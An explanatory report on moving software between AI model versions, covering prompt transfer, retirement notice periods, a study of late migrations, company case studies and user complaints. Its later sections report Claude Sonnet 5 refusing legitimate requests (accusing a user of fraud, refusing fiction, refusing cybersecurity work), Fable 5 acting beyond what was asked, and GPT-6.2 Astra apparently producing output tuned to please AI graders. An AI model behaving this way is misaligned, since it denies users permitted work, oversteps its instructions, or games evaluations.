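PromptBridge is a method for closing this gap without tuning a new prompt for every task. For each of 54 programming practice tasks, software searches for a good prompt for the old model and another for the new model. It repeatedly runs a prompt, scores the answers, shows the results to GPT-5 and asks for a better version. GPT-5 then compares the two sets of prompts and describes how they differ. When the company wants to move a prompt for another task to the new model, GPT-5 rewrites it according to that description, without needing test questions from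 that task.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on five programming tests.

| Test | GPT-4o, old prompt | o3, old prompt | o3, rewritten prompt | o3, prompt tuned for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| MBPP | 79.8 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| APPS | 12.0 | 32.7 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| xCodeEval | 37.0 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| CodeContests | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 58.8 |

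On average, o3 scored 6.3 points higher with a prompt tuned for it than with the old prompt, and 5.5 points higher with the rewritten prompt. The "loss" is measured against what o3 could have scored with a tuned prompt. A company that switched to o3 and kept its old prompt would still have scored higher on four of the five tests, by a wide margin on three, and slightly lower on MBPP.

These results are weaker evidence about tuned prompts than they seem, because the old prompt probably wasn't tuned for GPT-4o. The paper says elsewhere that this prompt "can also be viewed as a default prompt". It also reports the same HumanEval score for Llama 3.1, 68.7%, with the default prompt, GPT-4o's prompt and the prompt tuned for GPT-5. The table therefore mainly shows that tuning a prompt for o3 helps, and doesn't show that tuning one for GPT-4o hurts performance on o3.

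A test on SWE-bench Verified is more convincing because it did start with a tuned prompt. Tuning raised o4-mini's score from 38.6% to 42.2%. Rewriting that prompt with PromptBridge gave relative gains of 27% for o3, 16% for Llama 3.1 and 2.5% for GPT-4o over reusing it unchanged. The differences in percentage points are smaller. The method did less well in a system of four cooperating agents, where rewritten prompts beat the old ones in only four of eight comparisons.

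Other studies have moved tuned prompts between models without rewriting them, with mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for seven models raised other models' accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 combinations and lowered it in 16. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite helped its own model the most but made five of the seven other models worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried the same with 11 models on a test of logical inference and found an average loss of 1.4%. A prompt that works very well on one model may therefore work no better than an ordinary prompt on another.

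A prompt shortened for one model can also fail on another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what a given model needed. The shortened prompts usually worked on other models too, but under one setting a prompt shortened for a Qwen model failed on all five others.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (2026) tested automatic prompt rewriting on 128,000 labelled examples. It found that instructions about meaning transferred reliably between models, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting needed adapting. When developers check an old prompt on a new model, the best place to start is probably with the parts of the answer that another program has to read.

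## What software projects do when a model is retired

A company that finds a new version worse can usually stay on the old one until the provider retires it, after which requests to the old model fail. OpenAI recommends tying an application to a dated snapshot, but this protects the application from changes only until the snapshot is retired.

### Notice periods

Developers reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did so 61 days later, 14 months after the date in the model's full name, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The shorter name without a date stopped working too. Requests to a retired Claude model return a "not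 found" error. For most current models, Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not plan to retire them, usually a year after release.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after OpenAI announced the shutdown. But on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving half the promised notice. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list of shutdowns gives no reason for these two. In January, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT app users only 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave the app, while developers kept access to it.

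Google now redirects requests for some old models to newer ones. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a shutdown as turning the model off completely, and gave only an "earliest" shutdown date for most models. Google was already redirecting requests for some preview models that year, and in October 2026 it did the same for two generally available models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It announced the replacement for Gemini 3.7 Flash and redirected its traffic on the same day, eight weeks after the model became generally available. Google gave 29 days' notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and is giving 14 for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

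Redirecting requests prevents most outages, but it switches the application to a different model without any change to its code. The regressions described in the previous section can then appear without an error message.

### How late projects switch

The largest study of how developers respond to model retirements is *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a project, each with a short message) that moved away from retired models. He found 22,555 such commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026.

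Software matched 5,139 of these commits to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A commit counted only if its message named the retired model and included a word such as "replace" or "migrate". Kim removed commits that switched to the retired model, for example from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash before Google retired the latter. 3,933 of the matches concerned models that had already shut down.

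Two graduate researchers then independently labelled a sample of 300 matches. They agreed closely, but judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. Many of the others only updated a list of models or documentation. Such false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so the raw figure of 72% for late commits was too low. After correcting for this, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The median commit came 39 days after shutdown.

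The paper's abstract describes these late migrations as coming after the application had started failing, which is an overstatement. The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. If those shares hold for the full set, about a third of all migrations were late repairs. Some of the planned changes may also have fixed faults that their messages didn't mention.

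The 82% figure is best read as the share who were late among projects that reacted to a retirement and said so publicly, not among all users of these models. Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before the announcement, and the search missed developers who upgraded without naming the old model. Many of those people would have been early. But the search also missed abandoned projects that never switched.

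Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, migrations were late as often in later rounds as in the first (73%), although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

### Does longer notice help?

An estimated 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for the retirements in the study. The lowest share, 13%, was for the Assistants API, a service that OpenAI closed after a year's notice. The table shows some individual retirements, before the correction for false matches.

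| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

(The paper's text gives 13% for the Assistants API and its table 14%.)

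Kim also fitted a statistical model in which the odds of a late migration fall as notice grows. Its main estimate implies that doubling the notice cuts those odds by about 61%. If 89% of migrations were late with two months' notice, about 76% would be late with four.

The relationship between notice and late share depends heavily on the Assistants API. The five retirements with 60 to 76 days' notice had an average late share of 87%, and the five with 179 to 234 days had 77%, so tripling the notice went with a fairly small improvement. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead, whereas switching models can mean changing one name.

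The Assistants API's 13% share of late migrations is also probably too low. The service shut down on 26 August 2026 and the search ended in September, so late migrations had only about five weeks to appear. Across the study, only 27% of late migrations came within a month of shutdown. If the Assistants API followed the same pattern, its final share would be nearer 40%. That would still be much lower than for any other retirement in the table, so a year's notice may well help, but one unusual case isn't enough to estimate by how much.

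Developers seem to respond to how firm a shutdown date is, as well as how far away it is. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, projects made 25 times as many commits moving off the retired model as in a typical week beforehand. Google first published only an earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash and later postponed the shutdown. Projects moved off that model at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week, both before and after the date.

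### What broke, and how much code changed

The researchers found breakage in 63% of genuine late migrations from Anthropic's models, 29% of those from Google's and 19% of those from OpenAI's. Usually a feature stopped with an error, but in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, before or after shutdown, the application caught the error and showed something that looked like a normal result. For example, one application that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

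Changing the model name didn't always restore service, because a newer model can reject settings that the old one accepted. About 7.5% of the matched commits mentioned changes to such settings. The latest version of Anthropic's API, from October 2026, returns an error if a request sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Anthropic tells developers to guide the model through the prompt instead, so developers who used to set a number now depend on how well the model follows instructions.

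Most migrations were small. The table gives medians by type of application.

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tool use | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

When a base model is retired, any versions that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples, are retired too, and the developers have to train replacements. That will soon be harder at OpenAI. From 6 January 2027, existing customers can't start new training jobs through its self-service tool, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will shut down on 14 January.

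In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program itself, because the model's name was written into the code instead of a settings file. In 26%, they had to change three or more files.

Lines of code are a poor measure of effort. A six-line commit might take five minutes or follow a week of testing, and public commits don't record staff hours. Public commits also leave out private company software and the work of people who build without writing code. Make, an automation service, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail. A user who fixes such a workflow by choosing another model leaves no record on GitHub.

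Few of the matched commits show any work beyond switching models. Only 8% changed prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, a saved set of tests for finding things that have stopped working. About 11% added a line of code that checks a result. Some developers may have tested without saying so. Those who didn't test can't know whether their old prompts still work, so the 8% doesn't show how many prompts needed rewriting.

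### When prompts need rewriting

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, a company whose software lets people search business databases in ordinary language, had to change models twice. Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut down that model, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would end GPT-4.5-preview, and Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1.

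The product turns a question into database operations, with an average of 33 model calls per question. With its old prompts, it passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Even these small drops broke the company's automated release process. GPT-4.1 might leave out the sorting step when a user asked for something "over time", because the prompt didn't explicitly require it. GPT-4.5-preview also added messages that the rest of the software couldn't read.

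Tursio's prompts grew from a few lines to about a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed all the tests. For example, the old prompt for extracting filters from a question had a few short instructions, followed by examples. The new one sets an exact output format, requires the model to infer columns that the user doesn't name, and specifies what to return when there are no filters. Tripathi and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally than its predecessor. If so, this is another case of better instruction following breaking an application that relied on unstated requirements.

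The company used the experience to build a set of 110 test questions drawn from customers' use, graded easy, moderate and hard. The hard questions include ones that had failed on earlier switches, or that leave a step implicit. Its procedure for later migrations has five steps:

1. Run the 110 questions on the new model to find the tasks that fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to decide what to change.
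4. Run the questions again, and repeat the rewriting until all of them pass.
5. Run the product's ordinary regression tests. If any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues report that the procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks. These are elapsed times, and the paper gives no figures for staff hours or money. The company is also reporting on its own method, and a second migration would probably go faster anyway because the staff had done it before.

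### When testing is most of the work

Verint, which sells software for call centres, has a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) write in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that such changes come about every 12 months and affect every product built on the model. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models.

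Verint's procedure removes candidates in stages, starting with the checks that take the least effort. Eleven models passed its review of cost, privacy, licensing and regional availability. Verint then dropped two open OpenAI models because they couldn't reliably produce the required output format. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it.

The next step was to compare how often each model answered correctly and how often it said that it didn't know. Verint used another language model to check the answers, after measuring how often this checker was wrong. Three people marked a sample of answers together without seeing the checker's verdicts. Let $t$ be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, then

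$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{t}{t+f},\qquad P(\text{right}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{1-t}{2-t-f}.$$

On Verint's own questions, $t$ was about 0.91 and $f$ about 0.38. An accepted answer was therefore right about 71% of the time and a rejected one about 13% of the time. If the checker accepts ten more answers per hundred from one model than from another, the expected difference in correct answers is only about six per hundred. Casey and colleagues repeated the calculation with many plausible values of $t$ and $f$ to get a range for each comparison.

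They dropped three models that weren't clearly better than Claude 3 Haiku and one that was too slow. They then checked the remaining models' answers for unwanted phrases such as "according to" and for odd lengths, and made the final choice by price and region. Qwen3-32B became the main replacement, with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite handling requests that include files. Qwen3-32B's estimated share of correct answers was 9.8 points higher than the old model's on Verint's questions and 6.4 points higher on a public test. It was also cheaper and faster.

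Rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite brought no clear benefit. Casey and colleagues tried editing it by hand, using Amazon's rewriting tool and running an automatic search for better wording. No version was clearly better on both tests, and the one from Amazon's tool scored about three points lower on the public test. The prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku also worked well on most of the other models.

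Verint's results may differ from Tursio's because the two products use the model's output differently. People read most of Verint's answers and can tolerate some variation in wording. Tursio's software turns the output into a database query, where one wrong column name makes the result useless. Verint's tests were also small and only in English, so they could have missed modest gains from a better prompt.

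### Which remedies reduce which costs

The simplest remedy is to warn developers. OpenAI lets software look up a model's shutdown date automatically, so a daily check could alert a developer months in advance. Kim suggests a similar check that blocks the release of new code that names a model close to retirement. It would work only for projects that somebody still maintains, and it prevents an outage but doesn't show whether the replacement behaves well.

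An abstraction layer is code between an application and its models that lets developers change models in one place. In Kim's study, projects that already had a layer changed a median of four files and added 20 lines during a migration, compared with two files and eight lines for projects without one. Kim, however, concludes that having a layer makes a migration smaller. Larger applications may be more likely to have a layer, which would hide a real reduction. Migrations were late about as often with a layer (70%) as without one (72%). Adding a layer during a migration took a median of 164 lines. For a simple application, keeping the model's name in a settings file gives much of the same benefit for far less work.

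A regression suite can show whether a prompt still works, which a layer or a settings file cannot. It is probably the most useful remedy for applications where small changes matter. Building one takes work, because Tursio's staff had to understand each dataset to write good questions and still checked them by hand. But the same questions can be reused for the next migration. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend running such tests continuously, because a provider can change a model even when the customer's code stays the same. Testing tools can also be retired. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another product.

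Software can also help people find the differences between two models. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, built at Adobe, that shows both models' outputs side by side and uses a language model to describe how they differ. In a study, 12 people found 165 planted errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet in the same time. However, when the tool was used to mark every output containing a given error, it found only 38% of them, so it is better for discovering a type of problem than for counting how often it happens.

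Longer notice gives developers more time for this work. Kim argues that it would cost providers little, since only 8% of migrations that named a new model went to another company. But that counts only lost customers. Keeping an old model running also uses capacity, which Anthropic frees for new models by retiring old ones. Some providers sell extra time instead. OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Amazon's Bedrock service gives existing users of some models at least three more months, possibly at a different price, according to HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*.

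Open weights, the downloadable files that contain a model, are the only remedy here that lets a company keep the same model for as long as it wants. The company then has to run the model on its own or rented computers. Verint rejected some models because dedicated hosting outside the United States would have cost too much. If a company instead pays a host to serve an open model, the host can retire it too, often with less warning. DigitalOcean, for example, gives 14 days' notice. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point, but customers can't use them in the meantime.

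## What developers and users report about newer models

Model makers publish guides for developers moving prompts to a new version. The guides include few measurements to support their claims of improvement, but they are better evidence about the side effects they help developers work around, because a company has little reason to invent problems with its own product.

### More literal models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes "more literal instruction following" in the model, which doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests that the user didn't make. Someone who describes a format for the first section of a report may have to add that it applies to every section. The effect is strongest at low "effort" settings, which limit how much work the model puts into a response. Anthropic presents the change as an advantage for developers with carefully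 tuned prompts.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at following instructions, but also more sensitive to whatever else it reads. Coding agents read files of project rules and "skills", which are saved instructions for particular kinds of task. If one of these files is unclear or conflicts with another, GPT-6 Astra may stop work early. Old instructions that earlier models ignored can also affect what it does. OpenAI strongly recommends checking all of these files, and suggests telling the model to quote the instruction that made it pause.

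GPT-6 Astra also asks questions where earlier models would have made an assumption. For developers who don't want this, OpenAI supplies a prompt meant to make the model treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as requests to do the work. Most single-attempt tests give no credit for asking questions, so OpenAI evidently wasn't training only for such tests.

### A code-review prompt, before and after

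Anthropic gives an example of an old prompt that needs rewriting, in which a model looking for bugs in code is instructed to "only report high-severity issues".

Suppose the code has 20 bugs, five of them serious. An older model finds the five serious bugs and seven minor ones, and reports all 12 despite the instruction. Sonnet 5 finds 16 bugs but reports only the five serious ones. Sonnet 5 found more bugs and followed the prompt better, but its recall, the share of all the bugs that it reports, is 25%, compared with 60% for the older model.

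The new prompt begins "Report every issue you find, including ones you are uncertain about". The model also has to give a confidence level and a severity estimate for each bug, so that a later step can filter them. If developers want the model itself to filter, Anthropic recommends using a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could make a test fail, instead of words like "important".

The old prompt worked only because the older model didn't follow it exactly. This explanation is convenient for Anthropic, since it means the customer's wording caused the lower score. But a developer can check it by running both prompts on code with known bugs. If recall stays low with the new prompt, the wording wasn't the problem.

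### What to cut from old prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers to shorten their prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often spell out a process in detail because earlier models needed the help, but that detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. A brief instruction now usually works as well as a list of everything to avoid.

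The table shows some of the lines that OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers to change.

| In the old prompt | New model | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step description of the process | GPT-5.5 | Reduce or remove it unless the product needs that exact process |
| Today's date | GPT-5.5 | Remove it, because the model already has it |
| "After every 3 tool calls, summarize progress" | Claude Sonnet 5 | Try removing it, because the model gives regular updates anyway |
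| Instructions to check its own work | Claude Opus 5 | Remove them, because they cause excessive checking |
| Instructions to explain its reasoning in the answer | Claude Fable 5 | Remove them, because they can trigger a refusal |
| Long list of banned formatting | Claude Fable 5.1 | Remove or shorten it, because the model already uses less formatting |

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The company's coding evaluations showed no measurable loss. This is good evidence that the models didn't need those instructions to write working code, but weaker evidence about habits that the evaluations don't check.

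The advice also differs between models from the same company. Unlike Sonnet 5, Fable 5.2 sometimes gives few progress updates, so developers should ask for them. Anthropic now has nine model-specific guides besides its general one. A company that uses several Claude models may need a different prompt for each.

Some defaults remain hard to change by instruction. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought before answering at medium effort or above, even when told to answer directly without deliberating. To prevent this, developers have to lower the effort setting.

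Both claims about newer models, that they follow instructions more precisely and that they have strong defaults, are true of Sonnet 5's web design. The model tends to use one visual style, and if a user says "don't use that color", it usually switches to another fixed set of colors rather than becoming more varied. But it follows a detailed specification precisely, down to the exact colors and corner rounding. Anthropic suggests asking for four different designs and letting the user choose one.

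### Following the intent behind an instruction

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that models should serve what people value, within boundaries OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Models should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

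On this view, an instruction is evidence of what the user wants. It is usually the best evidence, but a model may depart from the wording if the context suggests that the user wants something else.

Suppose a tenant wants to post a letter on a public forum without naming anyone, and asks a model to replace the landlord's name with "the landlord" throughout. A literal model also changes the greeting, so the letter begins "Dear the landlord". A model that infers intent leaves the name in the greeting and the address. Most tenants would prefer that, but here it means the landlord is still named in the two most visible places, even though the tenant wrote "throughout".

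The tenant can fix this by explaining what the letter is for. Anthropic similarly advises Fable 5 users to say who the work is for and what it will be used for. So a model that judges intent may be easier to steer with reasons than with exact wording. For a program that makes the same replacement in 10,000 letters, the literal model is probably safer, because it makes the same mistake every time and someone will notice it.

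A model that acts on its own reading of a request can also do things nobody asked for. Anthropic warns that Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email or makes backup copies of code without being asked. To prevent this, developers can tell the model that users who describe a problem or think out loud want an assessment and no changes. By contrast, OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-6 Astra mostly encourage the model to act without asking.

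### Complaints about Claude

In April, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash among some of Claude's heaviest users. Many developers said that Claude increasingly failed to follow instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work.

Complaints in July were more about a model that argued. *Claude Sonnet 5上线后遭大量投诉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test by the technology site Neowin. When told not to end its answers with questions, Sonnet 5 opened almost every answer by saying that it needed to remember not to ask follow-up questions. If such an answer ends without a question, it satisfies the constraint and will pass a program that checks only the ending, but the announcement at the start is an irritating side effect.

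The same article includes complaints from Reddit. One user wrote that they asked Sonnet 5 to match invoices with purchase orders, and it accused them of fraud and explained why fraud is wrong. Another wrote that Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 kept contradicting them, sometimes with invented arguments. After asking Sonnet 5 about its internal instructions, this user blamed the arguing on an instruction to push back and avoid flattery. Models can make up answers about their instructions, so asking them is a poor way to find the cause.

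In its own evaluation, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) than Sonnet 4.6. It added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Sonnet 5 also refused legitimate requests more often in cybersecurity tests with Claude Code. Training the model to agree less may well have made it object too much, but these results don't show how often it argues with ordinary users.

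The complaints don't apply equally to all of Anthropic's new models. In *IMPORTANT*, a blog post about running agents on Claude, markstouse reports that Sonnet 5 refused instructions that both Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 accepted. The post calls Fable 5 "magnificent but costly" and urges anyone whose product moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 to retest it immediately.

In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026), a journalist at Android Authority who also writes fiction, describes asking Sonnet 5 for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Sonnet 5 refused, even after Grush explained several times that it was fiction. When Grush started a new conversation with the same prompts, Sonnet 5 developed the story without objecting.

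Chance would often produce this inconsistency, which Grush considers the real problem. In a later retest, Claude pushed back in one of about six chats. If it refused the alien story at that rate, a second attempt would succeed 83% of the time. The inconsistency is still a nuisance, because a user who gives up after one refusal won't learn that another attempt would probably have worked.

Grush had the most trouble with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and the least with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards after a dispute with the US government over Fable 5, but has no direct evidence.

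### Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about three weeks after revising the Model Spec. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports early testers' complaints that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing and gave confusing answers. *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Theo Browne called the release OpenAI's worst model launch ever and that Matt Shumer, the former head of the AI company HyperWrite, found the model basically unusable.

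The same model was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out how to play unfamiliar games. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a similar contrast in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He says the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured a tendency like this in training versions of the older o3, but Mowshowitz's view of Astra is an impression based on use and other people's reports.

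Even Browne praised Astra's code, its use of computers and its ability to spot problems that other models miss. His tests are unusual. One project, rewriting the TypeScript programming language's software in Rust, had already cost him more than $300,000 in model fees, and a model can fail at that and still be easy to steer in a short conversation. 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), a hands-on review from China, calls the bad reception somewhat unfair. Mowshowitz judges that most feedback was negative but some people like the model.

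OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Keverenge reports that OpenAI also believes some reviewers missed last-minute improvements. If so, some of the early criticism applies to a version the public never used.

### How common are these problems?

User reports are good at revealing kinds of failure that researchers haven't thought to test for. Researchers could easily test Neowin's observation, for example, by sending Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 the same few hundred prompts with an instruction not to end with a question, and counting how many of each model's answers mention that instruction.

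They are much worse at showing how often a failure happens. Grush's article includes a reader poll with 168 votes. In it, 36% said that Claude had become "way too preachy", 14% had run into a problem once or twice, 39% had had no problems and 11% chose "other". The poll appeared in an article headlined as a complaint about Claude, so people with the same complaint were probably more likely to read it and vote. Let $k$ be how many times more likely they were to vote than everyone else. If $s$ is their share of the votes, their share of all users is

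$$p=\frac{s}{s+k(1-s)}.$$

With $s$ at 0.36, $p$ is 36% if $k$ is 1, about 10% if $k$ is 5, and under 3% if $k$ is 20. Nobody knows $k$, so the problem could be widespread or fairly rare, and more votes wouldn't settle which. Favourable reports have the same weakness, especially the early testers' successes that companies quote in their own guides.

Settings can also change with the model. Switching from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 without changing anything else turns on thinking, which was off by default. Sonnet 5 also splits text into smaller pieces, so the same text counts as about 30% more tokens. Anthropic warns that a length limit that suited Sonnet 4.6 may therefore cut off an equivalent answer from Sonnet 5. A developer who sees the unfinished answer may reasonably conclude that the new model ignores instructions, when raising the limit would fix the problem.

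Old prompts can cause the same confusion, as in the code-review example, so a report is weak evidence of how steerable a model is unless it includes the prompt.
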